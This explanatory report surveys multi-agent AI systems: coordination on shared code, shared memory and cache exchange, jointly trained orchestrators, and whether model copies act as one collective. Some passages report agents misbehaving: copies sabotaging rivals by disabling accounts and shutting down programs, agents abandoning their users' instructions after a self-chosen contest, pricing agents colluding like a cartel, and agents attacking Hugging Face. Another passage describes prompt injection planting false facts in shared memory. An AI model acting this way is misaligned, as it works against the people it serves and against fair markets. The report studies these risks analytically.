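*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the hard cases by giving two agents separate requests that affected the same code. Contradictory requests called for different changes to the same lines, though a careful programmer could satisfy both. Complementary requests required the agents to agree on an interface, the point where two pieces of code exchange data. Without that agreement, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other agent's code expects a dictionary. The table shows how often Claude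 Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost of contradictory pairs, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two agents at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| As above, and each agent sees both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
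| Two agents taking turns | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

Messages alone helped very little. Agents usually discussed the right piece of code, and they reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations about contradictory requests. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only about a fifth before making their first edit. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) describes a related problem, in which agents agree on where to edit but not on what to write.

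Taking turns closed most of the gap at almost no extra cost, because the second agent could see and adapt to the first one's finished code. This is practical for two agents, but with a hundred, each might have to wait for 99 others. Showing the agents each other's requests worked slightly better but cost more than twice as much. It seems to have worked mainly by helping them divide the job. In 85% of conversations about contradictory requests, they put one agent in charge of the disputed code. Runs in which they did this succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest, though some of this difference may be because easier cases are also easier to assign.

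Agents can therefore share information and still divide the work. They need enough shared information to see where their jobs overlap, and once they have assigned the overlap to one agent, they can mostly work separately. The information has to come early and be specific. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found that scheduling the work in advance was more effective than detecting conflicts afterwards, and that vague warnings were nearly useless.

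Mediratta and colleagues chose cases that require coordination, so their results don't show how often companies face such cases. Even with good planning, work can't always be divided cleanly. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) points out that agents assigned separate files may still read or edit shared files outside their assignments, so its system coordinates agents only where their files overlap. Assigning each file to one agent also doesn't prevent all merge conflicts, because a branch's history can bring them in. In a sample of 715 pairs of pull requests, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 47.3% of the merge conflicts were between agents that had written to no files in common.

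Code can merge cleanly and still not work. In 53% of the failures on complementary requests in the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, the code merged without a conflict, but its parts didn't match on a name or a data format. Neither Cursor's count of conflicts nor Anthropic's merge fraction would detect such mismatches. Cursor's test suite would, so Cursor's 100% scores are more convincing than its low conflict count.

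*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which no agent was responsible for an interface. A lead agent rebuilding the programming language Lua wrote the core and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a different worker. Two libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent provided it. A single agent on the same task passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of those tests depended on that access.

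Working as a team may also lead agents to divide code more cleanly. On one long task, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone wrote 7,728 lines in a single file, while a team wrote 22 files, none with more than 12% of the code. This fits the programmer Melvin Conway's observation that software mirrors the structure of the team that writes it. But newer models increasingly divide code without a team. Across three long tasks, a single agent wrote a median of one file with GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On randomly chosen tasks, teams scored only about one to five points higher than single agents and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much, so a company could often avoid the coordination problem by merging its agents into one.

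Dividing work among agents succeeds only if their assignments are compatible. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model each had to translate the same server program into a different programming language, without knowing at first about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, agents sabotaged their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. These agents needed a common goal, or a person to choose between their instructions.

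### Research, customer service and finance

Software has unusually good tools for finding mistakes. A compiler can detect that two pieces of code don't fit together, and tests can show that the product doesn't work. Lin reports that Cursor's design also works for mathematics and for speeding up graphics-chip code, but results in those fields can often be checked automatically too. Reports and business decisions rarely have comparable automatic checks.

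Research is easier to divide than software because, as Lyu and colleagues explain, people working in search, research and mathematics can usually check a result and don't have to join the pieces into one working system. The bicycle maker's market report fits this description until the agents write it up. If sales were counted differently in the two regions, no compiler will flag the mismatch. The cheapest remedy may be a line in a shared document saying how to count sales, or a single agent that writes everything, as in Cohere's best-value teams.

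Customer service should need even less coupling, because most customers' problems are unrelated. Agents would interfere mainly when two of them dealt with the same customer, such as when one approved a refund by email while another refused it in a chat. Giving each case one owner would prevent most of this. Cases that pass from one agent to another also need shared memory. Khandelwal's *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* describes a Cursor engineer who took over urgent technical problems from a colleague. The engineer's agent already had information on which incidents were open and what work was under way. This is a single example from the company that sells the product, but the same need arises whenever a support case outlasts a shift.

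Kim and colleagues found that financial analysis divides well among agents, but choosing an investment is different because the decisive facts may be spread across several of them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions about hiring, investment and property. It split up the facts much as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did, so that the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case, so the problem in decisions like these comes from dividing the information.

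## Is the industry moving toward shared context and shared memory?

Products have moved partway toward showing every agent everything, the obvious remedy when a decision goes wrong because each agent has only some of the facts. Anthropic now offers memory that many agents can read and write, and Claude Code can start a worker with a full copy of the conversation so far. But ordinary workers in these products still start without that conversation. Cognition once argued for sharing all context between agents, but has since found that one of its agents works best without any shared context.

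### Cognition's argument against agent teams

In June 2025, Cognition advised developers not to build teams of agents. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of a team asked to copy the phone game Flappy Bird. The agent assigned the moving background misunderstands and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The agent assigned the bird makes one that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two.

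Copying the user's request to both workers may not fix this, because in a real product the lead agent has usually talked with the user for several turns and looked things up before dividing the work, and any of those details can change what a subtask means. Yan therefore wants agents to share full records of their work, not just messages. Workers that run at the same time can still produce incompatible work, because neither can see what the other is doing. The bird and the background may both suit the request but clash in style. Yan argues that every action involves unstated decisions, and that conflicting decisions produce bad results.

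The simplest design that avoids both problems is one agent with one continuous history. For jobs too long for one context, Yan suggests using a separate model to compress the history into its main events and decisions. This is hard to do well, and Cognition trained a smaller model to do it. *Why Cognition does not use multi agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) summarizes a talk in which Cognition advised anyone who did use workers to show them everything the main agent had seen and done.

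Yan starts by arguing for shared context but ends up favouring merging the agents, because two agents working at the same time can't know each other's decisions as they make them, however much history they share beforehand. Yan relied on Cognition's experience and an invented example, but the later experiment by Mediratta and colleagues supports the argument for overlapping requests, where one agent did much better than two that were unaware of each other.

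### What Cognition does now

Ten months later, Cognition was selling agent teams. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still advises against having several agents write in parallel, but describes three designs in which extra agents help.

In one design, Devin writes code and a separate agent, Devin Review, looks for bugs. Devin Review finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe. Cognition got the best results when the two agents shared no context beforehand, the opposite of its earlier advice. A reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions has to work backwards from the code, so it can question an instruction that was itself a mistake. It also has a short context, while the agent that wrote the code may have hours of history. The figures are Cognition's own, and Yan gives none for a reviewer that shares the coding agent's context.

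In a contrasting design, a cheaper model does the work and can call a stronger one for advice. The cheaper model often fails to identify which details matter, so Cognition gives the stronger model a full copy of the cheaper one's context. This didn't work well with Cognition's own SWE-1.5, which was too weak to detect when it needed help. It worked better between two strong models, and Cognition has paired Claude and GPT this way in its product.

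In the third design, a manager Devin divides a large job among child Devins. Cognition announced in *Devin can now manage Devins* that this feature was available to all users. The children don't share the manager's state, although managers tended to act as if they did. Children also didn't pass discoveries to one another unless Cognition arranged it.

### Four ways to share information

Agents can share information more or less closely, from sending messages to reusing the numbers a model computes as it reads.

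| What agents share | What it saves | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in a common format | Building a separate connection for each pair of systems | In products |
| Files and task lists | Retelling results and duplicating work | In products, though Claude Code's agent teams are experimental |
| Memory that outlasts a session | Learning the same thing again | In products |
| Internal computation | Reprocessing text, or writing it at all | Reuse of stored text in products; direct exchange between agents in research |

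### Messages

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common format for connecting agents to tools and data. With it, ten agents and twenty tools need 30 adapters instead of as many as 200. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 to let one agent give a task to another and receive the result, even if different companies built them.

Neither protocol requires an agent to reveal its context, so both make it easier to keep agents separate as well as to connect them. Messages alone may not help much with closely related work, as in the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues. That result concerns messages in general rather than either protocol.

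MCP is part of everyday products. Cognition's manager Devin coordinates its child agents through an internal version of MCP, and developers who use Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for them, list the MCP connections each agent may use. Agents that work for other agents seem to be much rarer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 92.5% of the deployed agents in its survey of developers mainly served people. The rest served other software, which could mean ordinary programs as well as agents.

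### Files and task lists

In Managed Agents, all the agents in a session share the same files and login credentials, but each has its own conversation history, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*. The newest configuration turns delegation on by default. The lead agent can have up to 25 workers at a time, and those workers can't delegate further.

The lead can also write a program that runs many agents in phases and passes results from one to the next. Once the program is running, the lead can't send follow-up messages to those agents. Control is still central, but the program, rather than an agent, determines what happens next.

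Agents in a Claude Code agent team share a task list. An agent can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, and a file lock stops two agents from claiming the same one. However, Anthropic still calls these teams experimental in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* and keeps them disabled by default. It recommends a single session or ordinary subagents (workers that report to one main agent) for sequential tasks and for edits to the same file.

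Experiments with shared files have had mixed results. Teams that shared files did better than independent agents on Park and colleagues' puzzle games, but locks on a shared file badly slowed Cursor's early system.

### Memory across sessions

A session in Managed Agents normally starts with an empty context. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, which provide shared memory but not shared context. Each store is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. It can hold 2,000 documents of about 25,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in all, 50 times the size of a million-token context window.

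Developers can attach one store to many sessions. The bicycle maker could keep a store of company standards, including the rule that sales figures count units, and attach it to every research session. It could also keep a separate store for each customer or department.

Anthropic also offers a scheduled process called "dreaming", which searches past sessions and memory stores for recurring mistakes and successful methods, then reorganizes the memory. Developers can let it make changes automatically or review them first. Anthropic says in *New in Claude Managed Agents* that dreaming finds patterns no single agent can see. If that is right, a group of agents can learn from its members' combined experience without further training.

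The evidence that shared memory improves results comes mostly from the companies that sell it. Anthropic tuned its memory feature on internal benchmarks for agents that "share what they've learned with each other", according to its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. Cognition (2026) has proposed a format for storing records of agents' work alongside the code they write, so that later agents can use them. Cognition, which is promoting the format, predicts that it will make agents a lot smarter.

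### Copies of a conversation

Claude Code gives an ordinary subagent a fresh context and a written description of its task. A "fork" instead inherits the whole conversation, along with its instructions, tools and model. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends forks for jobs that need a lot of background, or for trying several approaches from the same starting point.

A fork's first request begins with the same text as the main agent's, so it can reuse the main agent's stored keys and values. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading a 200,000-token history costs 4 cents for a fork and $1.60 for a fresh worker, which has to process it as new input. Caching therefore makes it affordable to give workers a full history, as Yan wanted in 2025. Anthropic has turned forks on by default, so Claude can now start them without being asked. This is the clearest movement toward shared context in the products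 described here.

However, a fork receives the main conversation's context only once, at the split. After that, only its final result returns to the main conversation. Two forks assigned the bird and the background would know everything the user had said about the game, but they could still choose clashing styles.

### Exchanging internal computation

Latent communication goes further by passing internal numbers between agents instead of text, so neither agent has to write or process a message. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a typical method. The system joins the sender's KV cache to the receiver's at each layer of the model and renumbers the positions so that the two form one sequence. The receiver then continues as if it had read the sender's text.

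Latent communication works most easily between copies of the same model. Liu (2026) compares 18 works in *Beyond tokens*, and 12 of them assume identical models. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) proposes combining caches from models of different sizes with a weighted average, but the caches must still have the same shape. If latent communication proves useful, companies will have another reason to build teams from copies of one model.

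Supporters argue that text discards most of what a model has computed. Liu calculates that a single token can carry at most about 17 bits, while the internal state behind it has room for more than 40,000. But a message can contain many tokens, and most of that room may hold nothing the receiver needs. Sending the cache also takes time. The exchange is faster than text only if

time saved > setup + S/B + alignment + insertion

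where S is the size of the cache and B is the speed of the connection. A small open model such as Qwen3-8B stores roughly 150 kilobytes per token, so the cache for a 10,000-token history is about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with about 40 kilobytes of text. Between two agents on the same chip, this may not matter. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer alone takes about 1.2 seconds.

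According to *KVMARK* (2026), experiments have found consistent gains in accuracy over text in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether such gains come from the information in the cache. They gave the receiving agent the cache for a different question and measured

pairing effect = accuracy with the right cache − accuracy with another question's cache

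In the first task, the receiver needed the sender's information. The sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly. With a cache from an irrelevant list, it scored 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing. The cache can therefore carry information very well.

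On standard tests of mathematics, science and medicine, the receiver could already see the question, and it hardly mattered whether the cache it received was for that question or another. Cheng and colleagues estimated that, for the Qwen models, matching the cache to the question changed scores by no more than 2.8 points, the average gain reported for LatentMAS, the system they were testing. On the medical questions, blanking the cache lowered scores by 14.7 points, but substituting another question's cache lowered them by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needed a properly formed cache, but not the sender's reasoning about that question. Two other published systems did worse when the receiver needed private information, with one passing on part of it and the other passing on none that the test could detect.

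Latent communication is therefore most promising where agents hold different information, as they do when they divide up research. Few companies could use it today, because it requires access to both models' internals. Of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, 17 used closed models, whose developers don't give customers that access. The developers could still use it within their own services. People also can't read the exchange directly, and Liu recommends keeping text where people need to oversee the work or where the agents belong to different organizations.

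### How widely companies use agents

Most companies have not yet had to decide how much context their agents should share. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, but agent deployment was below 10% in nearly every business function.

The agents that companies deployed were mostly simple and closely supervised. Pan and colleagues received 306 survey responses between July and October 2025 and analysed the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In the interviews, 16 of 20 teams used workflows with the order of steps set in advance. Only one team let its agents explore freely, and it did so in a test environment.

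These teams deliberately gave up some capability for control, mostly because reliability was their biggest problem. An agent that stops after ten steps rarely fills its context, so its developer has little need for shared memory or a large team. But the survey counted steps and didn't measure shared information, so an agent that took only three steps could still write to a memory that the whole company uses. The survey also drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating its figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

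The figures are also about a year old, and use has grown quickly since. Yan reported in April 2026 that use of Devin among Cognition's largest customers had risen about eightfold in six months. That is a vendor's figure for one product, and it doesn't measure how many of those customers used more than one agent at a time.

### Reasons to keep agents apart

Products isolate subagents partly to improve results. In Anthropic's developer tools, a subagent's intermediate work stays in its own conversation, which Anthropic presents as a benefit. Claude Code's built-in search and planning agents also skip the project's standing instructions, which keeps them fast and cheap.

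Companies also need to control who can see what. An agent that answers questions for the bicycle maker's sales staff shouldn't be able to read salaries from a memory it shares with the personnel department. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, and one team they interviewed gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Anthropic's memory stores support this separation by letting a session have up to eight stores with different owners and permissions.

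Some defaults work against separation. In Managed Agents, login credentials apply to the whole session, so developers limit an agent by listing only the connections it needs. But the lead agent can create new workers during a session, and these receive all of its tools. Anthropic tells developers who want stricter limits to turn that option off. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* also favours sharing. It recommends that people and agents work in the same threads, and warns that employees who run their own separate agents duplicate work and break up the team's context.

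Using several models also limits integration. Half of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combined models. Some sent easy tasks to cheaper models or needed a separate one for speech, while others kept an old model running because a new version broke their workflow. In the survey, 59% of the 22 systems with data on this used more than one model. Different models can exchange text and files freely, but they generally can't exchange caches. A company that wants to be able to change suppliers therefore has a reason to avoid sharing caches, the tightest form of sharing.

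Shared memory also lets one mistake reach many agents. Agents can write to Anthropic's stores by default, and Anthropic warns that hidden instructions in a web page or a user's message could lead an agent to save false information, which agents in later sessions would treat as true. Suppose hidden instructions on a rival's website lead the bicycle maker's agent to record, falsely, that the company's Asian sales figures count revenue, not units. Every later report that uses the store could repeat the error, even if the agents working on it never visit the site. Anthropic doesn't say how often such attacks succeed.

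Caches can mislead agents too. When Cheng and colleagues gave a receiver the cache from another question's list, about 64% of its answers followed the wrong list, compared with 21% to 23% when the cache held irrelevant pairs. *KVMARK* proposes a hidden mark that would reveal whether someone had altered a cache between agents. The mark wouldn't reveal false information the sender already had.

When agents store their memory as text, a company can at least read it. Anthropic recommends read-only access for any memory store that agents don't need to change, and its system keeps every earlier version of each document. An employee could find the false note about sales figures, see which session wrote it and restore the previous version. The company would still have to find and correct any reports that agents had already based on the false note.

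## Does training agents together turn them into one collective?

Developers have begun to train models to work with other agents instead of only prompting them to. A customer can't easily remove a habit learned in training the way an employee can delete a false note from a shared folder. The training seems to have made some models better at dividing up a job. There is much less evidence that it gives them a common purpose, and copies of one model can still obstruct each other.

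### From prompts to training

In August 2025, *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, by the AI research organization Epoch AI, predicted that developers would train agents to coordinate. At the time, Anthropic's research system relied on long prompts that gave workers fixed roles, such as searching or adding citations, and told the lead agent how many workers to start. Epoch AI expected such prompts to become unnecessary, as happened with "let's think step by step", a phrase that people added to their questions until developers trained models to reason without it.

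It gave two main reasons. The first was that AI companies keep adding computing power and would spend some of it on letting agents practise together. Models could then learn by trial and error not to get in each other's way or start 50 agents for a simple job. The second was that an agent in the middle of a job usually knows more about how to divide the work than an engineer who wrote the prompt months earlier.

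Epoch AI also said that teams could be held back because some customers would rather pay less for a worse answer, and because teams help little when every part of a job needs the same context. It still thought most economically important work could be divided, which looks optimistic given how often single agents have matched teams on equal budgets. It expected major announcements of jointly trained models within a year or two but was much less sure about agents from rival companies.

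The announcements came on time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a training method about six months later, and OpenAI has since described its own work in general terms. But fixed roles haven't disappeared. Cursor's July 2026 system still bars planners from writing code and workers from planning.

In June 2025, OpenAI's Noam Brown compared AI models to cavemen because they worked in isolation. According to Understanding AI, earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". He attributed the eventual success at cooperation mainly to the models becoming more general and more powerful, and he gave few details of the method, so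 it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from joint training and how much from better models.

Even after successful training, a team of agents still has one disadvantage. In the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown said that a team uses computing power less efficiently than one agent because no member has all the context.

### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a model that can direct a team of workers. The model decides whether to start any workers, when to start them and what each should do. According to the Kimi website, it can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls, with no roles or workflow set in advance.

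Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and ran the workers on frozen earlier versions of the model. This avoids having to decide which agent deserves credit for a result. Suppose the bicycle maker's report is wrong because the Europe worker misread a table. Penalizing the whole team would make the Asia worker less likely to repeat work it did correctly. With frozen workers, the orchestrator treats their reports much like search results, and training only has to improve how the orchestrator divides and combines the work.

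The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The performance term depends on how well the team did the whole task. The parallel term rewards the orchestrator for starting workers, because it otherwise tended to do everything itself, a failure Moonshot calls serial collapse. That reward also gives the orchestrator an incentive to start many workers with nothing useful to do, so the finish term rewards subtasks that workers complete. An orchestrator could presumably still earn the finish reward with trivial subtasks, but Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end only performance counted.

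Moonshot also limited how long each attempt could take, measured in what it calls critical steps:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + slowest worker's steps)

The sum runs over the stages of the job. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three workers, and they take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41. If the orchestrator divides the same 60 steps evenly, the stage counts as 21. Ten more workers taking 20 steps each would leave the count at 21, although a customer would pay for 200 extra steps. The limit therefore encourages the orchestrator to save time but not tokens.

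The training tasks included searches across many sources and very long documents, which one agent could hardly finish within the limits. The prompts never told the model to use workers. Its accuracy and the number of workers it ran at once both rose during training.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
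| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

The team also reached a given level of accuracy on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent. However, a single agent that discarded its old history when its context filled up achieved four-fifths of the team's gain on BrowseComp. Moonshot's own test consists of tasks that suit a team. All these comparisons are with single agents, not with an untrained orchestrator directing the same workers, so they can't show how much the training contributed.

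A separate benchmark raises some doubt about that contribution. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares the average number of workers running at once with the speedup, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but its speedup was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The speedup depended on whether the orchestrator avoided needless waiting and repeated work, so training a model to use more workers doesn't necessarily teach it to use them well.

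Moonshot's method tightens control but leaves context separate, with each worker keeping its own memory and sending back only what the orchestrator needs. The training doesn't teach workers to help one another, so it is a partial form of joint training. OpenAI describes agents that message each other and pursue a joint objective, which is closer to full joint training.

### Why full joint training is hard

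If every agent on a team learns from the same result, that result reflects each agent's own work less as the team grows. Suppose a team's score is the sum of n independent contributions, one from each agent, that vary equally. Each agent's own work then accounts for 1/n of the variation in its reward, which is 10% in a team of ten and 1% in a team of a hundred.

Researchers have tried to assign credit more precisely, to particular agents, roles or turns. Crediting a single message requires estimating how the result would have changed without it. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works up to May 2026, half of them training methods, and found only one that made this estimate explicitly. Zhang found no method that trained a team to decide when to stop. Published methods have thus made more progress on dividing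 up work than on making individual messages useful or getting a team to stop on its own.

The companies with the most widely used agents have published even less. According to Zhang, the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes how they run agents in parallel but not whether the companies train the agents to coordinate.

### Identical weights, shared rewards and shared information

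Agents can act as a unit because they have the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), because training rewards them for the same result, or because they have the same information. Any of these can occur without the others, though people often treat them as one thing because a team of copies working on one project may have all three.

| Source of unity | What the agents share | An example without the other two |
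|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Habits and blind spots | Copies of one model negotiating for rival companies |
| Shared rewards | A result to aim for | Different models trained on a team score, each seeing only its own part of the task |
| Shared information | Facts to act on | Different models, working for rival sellers, that read the same public price list |

Copies of a model can have opposite aims, because each copy's instructions set whom it serves and what it tries to achieve. They can also have quite different information once each has its own history. Even one copy may have more than one point of view. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes reasoning models that developers rewarded only for correct answers. Their written reasoning began to include arguments between several perspectives, and prompting the models to produce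 more of these arguments improved their accuracy.

Agents can share a reward without being similar or knowing the same things. Long before language models, researchers had a standard mathematical model in which each agent observes only part of a situation and all agents receive the same reward. Similarly, members of a sales team with a joint bonus may have different skills and may not know what the others have promised customers.

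Developers can also train an agent to coordinate others without making them all alike. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes an orchestrator with four billion parameters, built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It directed larger models, including two other versions of Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The orchestrator first learned from 4,470 successful examples, then practised on 3,742 mathematics problems that a larger model had solved in some but not all of eight attempts. A company could therefore use a trained orchestrator and still choose the models it directs from several suppliers.

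### What copies do without being told

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 show how similarly copies of a model can behave without planning to. Of 30 agents, 18 named their code branches "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic let agents choose their own subjects in a writing workshop, several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Such habits can make agents worse at sharing a resource. In another experiment, agents had to send jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic suggests that a forum for agreeing on rules might help, but that would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate.

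Communication doesn't always help either. Anthropic's agents also played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all of them do it. The agents could talk to each other, and they all settled on the same strategy. But instead of working as a team, they all betrayed each other at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

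When Anthropic had agents set prices, similar behaviour benefited them. Three to eight agents, each aiming to maximize its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same amount. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and when they couldn't communicate directly, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

Identical weights may have made this easier, but they aren't the only explanation. Economists have long known that competing sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. Suppose n sellers share a profit of π per round. One that undercuts the rest takes nearly all of π once, and a price war then leaves everyone with nothing. If a seller values the next round's profit at a fraction δ of this round's, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

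(π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The minimum δ is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Quite different sellers could meet this condition if they cared enough about future profits. Anthropic didn't compare copies of one model with a mixed group, so its experiment shows that separately rewarded agents can act like a cartel, but not that their common weights were the cause.

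By the behavioural test that Jørgensen and colleagues proposed, the pricing agents look more like a collective than the agents in the prisoner's dilemma do, because a single goal, high joint profit, predicts their behaviour. They came to act this way without any shared reward. So companies that want agents to compete for them can't rely on giving each one a separate goal and removing its messaging tools.

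### When copies fail to pool what they know

Groups of copies can also fail when their members have the same goal. In Anthropic's pooled-facts test, four agents each held some of the evidence for a hiring or investment decision. For every model except Mythos 5, the groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time.

These scores are poor. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time (5 of 16 equally likely outcomes). Some groups did worse than that after a full discussion, in tests of 400 decisions per model. Research on people has found the same pattern. Members of a group tend not to mention facts that only they know, or don't press them once the others seem to agree.

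Identical weights probably don't help here, since every copy has the same tendency to go along with the group. Sharing all the facts would remove the problem, but large teams of agents work in separate contexts because they can't share everything.

### Copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's clearest evidence that shared weights don't create a shared purpose comes from a test in which three copies of the same model each had to translate the same program into a different language, and obstructed one another. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, and copies of every model assumed that the other copies were interfering on purpose.

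Nearly all the Mythos 5 runs still ended in a truce. In many of the truces across models, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, undid their interference and asked a person to decide. But greater ability didn't simply make agents more cooperative. The most capable models often shut the others out before reaching a truce, and they could do it faster.

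In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language made the program run best. One agent suggested the contest partly because it expected its own language to win. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The agents cooperated impressively, but they had chosen the rules themselves, and two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for. A customer who wants a loyal agent might not welcome this.

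### What training adds to shared memory

Joint training can change how agents use the facts that shared memory gives them. An agent with a shared folder still has to recognize that a fact matters to others, write it down and check what the others have written. The programming agents that Mediratta and colleagues tested left about a third of their messages unread. Anthropic found that every model understood in the abstract that agreement isn't necessarily evidence, but didn't act on this unless prompted. If training rewarded the whole group for its final answer, agents that volunteered what only they knew should do better, and training could strengthen that habit.

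This is a reasonable expectation more than an established result. Anthropic links better scores on the pooled-facts test to more intelligent models, but it doesn't report testing the same model before and after joint training. It also concludes that agents don't naturally coordinate just because they are more intelligent or individually well behaved. Its truce results support that conclusion better than its pooled-facts results do. Prompts can also supply some of the missing coordination habits. In Riedl's number game, telling agents to consider what the others might do was enough to make them take complementary roles.

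One clear advantage of training for a developer is that the habits come with the model. Agents working together for the first time, with an empty shared folder, can already have learned when to divide a job and how to report back. But this also makes the habits harder to control. A company can read a memory store and restore an earlier version, but taking away a jointly trained model's messaging tools leaves the tendency to cooperate in its weights. The model could still act on that tendency through any shared file or public list.

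*88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, 许's Chinese article on Patel's interview, reports Brown's warning that highly cooperative agents may jointly pursue the wrong reward. Brown blames misaligned values, rather than the use of many agents, for a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Even if Brown is right about the cause, training agents to help each other better would also make them more effective at pursuing a wrong goal they share.

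### Working with unfamiliar agents

An agent that learns to cooperate with copies of itself gets used to partners that think as it does and have no reason to deceive it. An agent from another company may think differently and have reason to deceive it. Dividing a job, writing clear assignments and waiting for results are skills that should carry over fairly well, since they don't depend much on who the worker is, but trust learned among copies may be misplaced with outsiders. Understanding AI asks whether outsiders could trick a collaborative model into working against its own user, or whether agents could persuade one another to adopt goals that none of their users wanted.

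The published training methods provide little evidence of how a trained orchestrator would work with strangers or rivals. Moonshot trained its orchestrator with small workers first and larger ones later, so it had some practice with different partners, but all of them worked for it. The small Qwen orchestrator trained with models from two companies, but those weren't strangers or rivals either. Moonshot does seem interested in mixed teams. Zhang notes that its next model, Kimi K2.6, raised the maximum to 300 workers and 4,000 steps and came with a preview of a feature for coordinating agents from different developers.

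One of Anthropic's experiments tests part of the problem by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four other agents. One of the four lied at a fixed rate, and Anthropic never warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar when its claims contradicted the rest. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

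The four sources followed a script and couldn't argue back or change tactics, so real strangers might be harder to handle. Training agents to be more suspicious wouldn't be enough, because an agent that ignores a lone source will also ignore a colleague who is the only one with the deciding fact. People deal with this partly through reputations, courts and other institutions that penalize lying. Evans and colleagues think AI agents will need similar institutions, with defined roles that any suitable agent could fill, much as a court depends more on having a judge than on who the judge is. On that view, agents from different developers could work together reliably without becoming one collective.

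## Why might a market favour unified collectives whatever its members prefer?

Even if agents from different developers could work together without becoming one collective, companies might not be able to afford to keep them separate. Suppose customers keep buying whatever works best, and tightly integrated collectives work best. Such collectives could then spread even if most developers and customers would rather have looser ones. The argument has five steps:

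1. Agent systems differ in how tightly their designs integrate the agents.
2. Tighter designs do better work or cost less.
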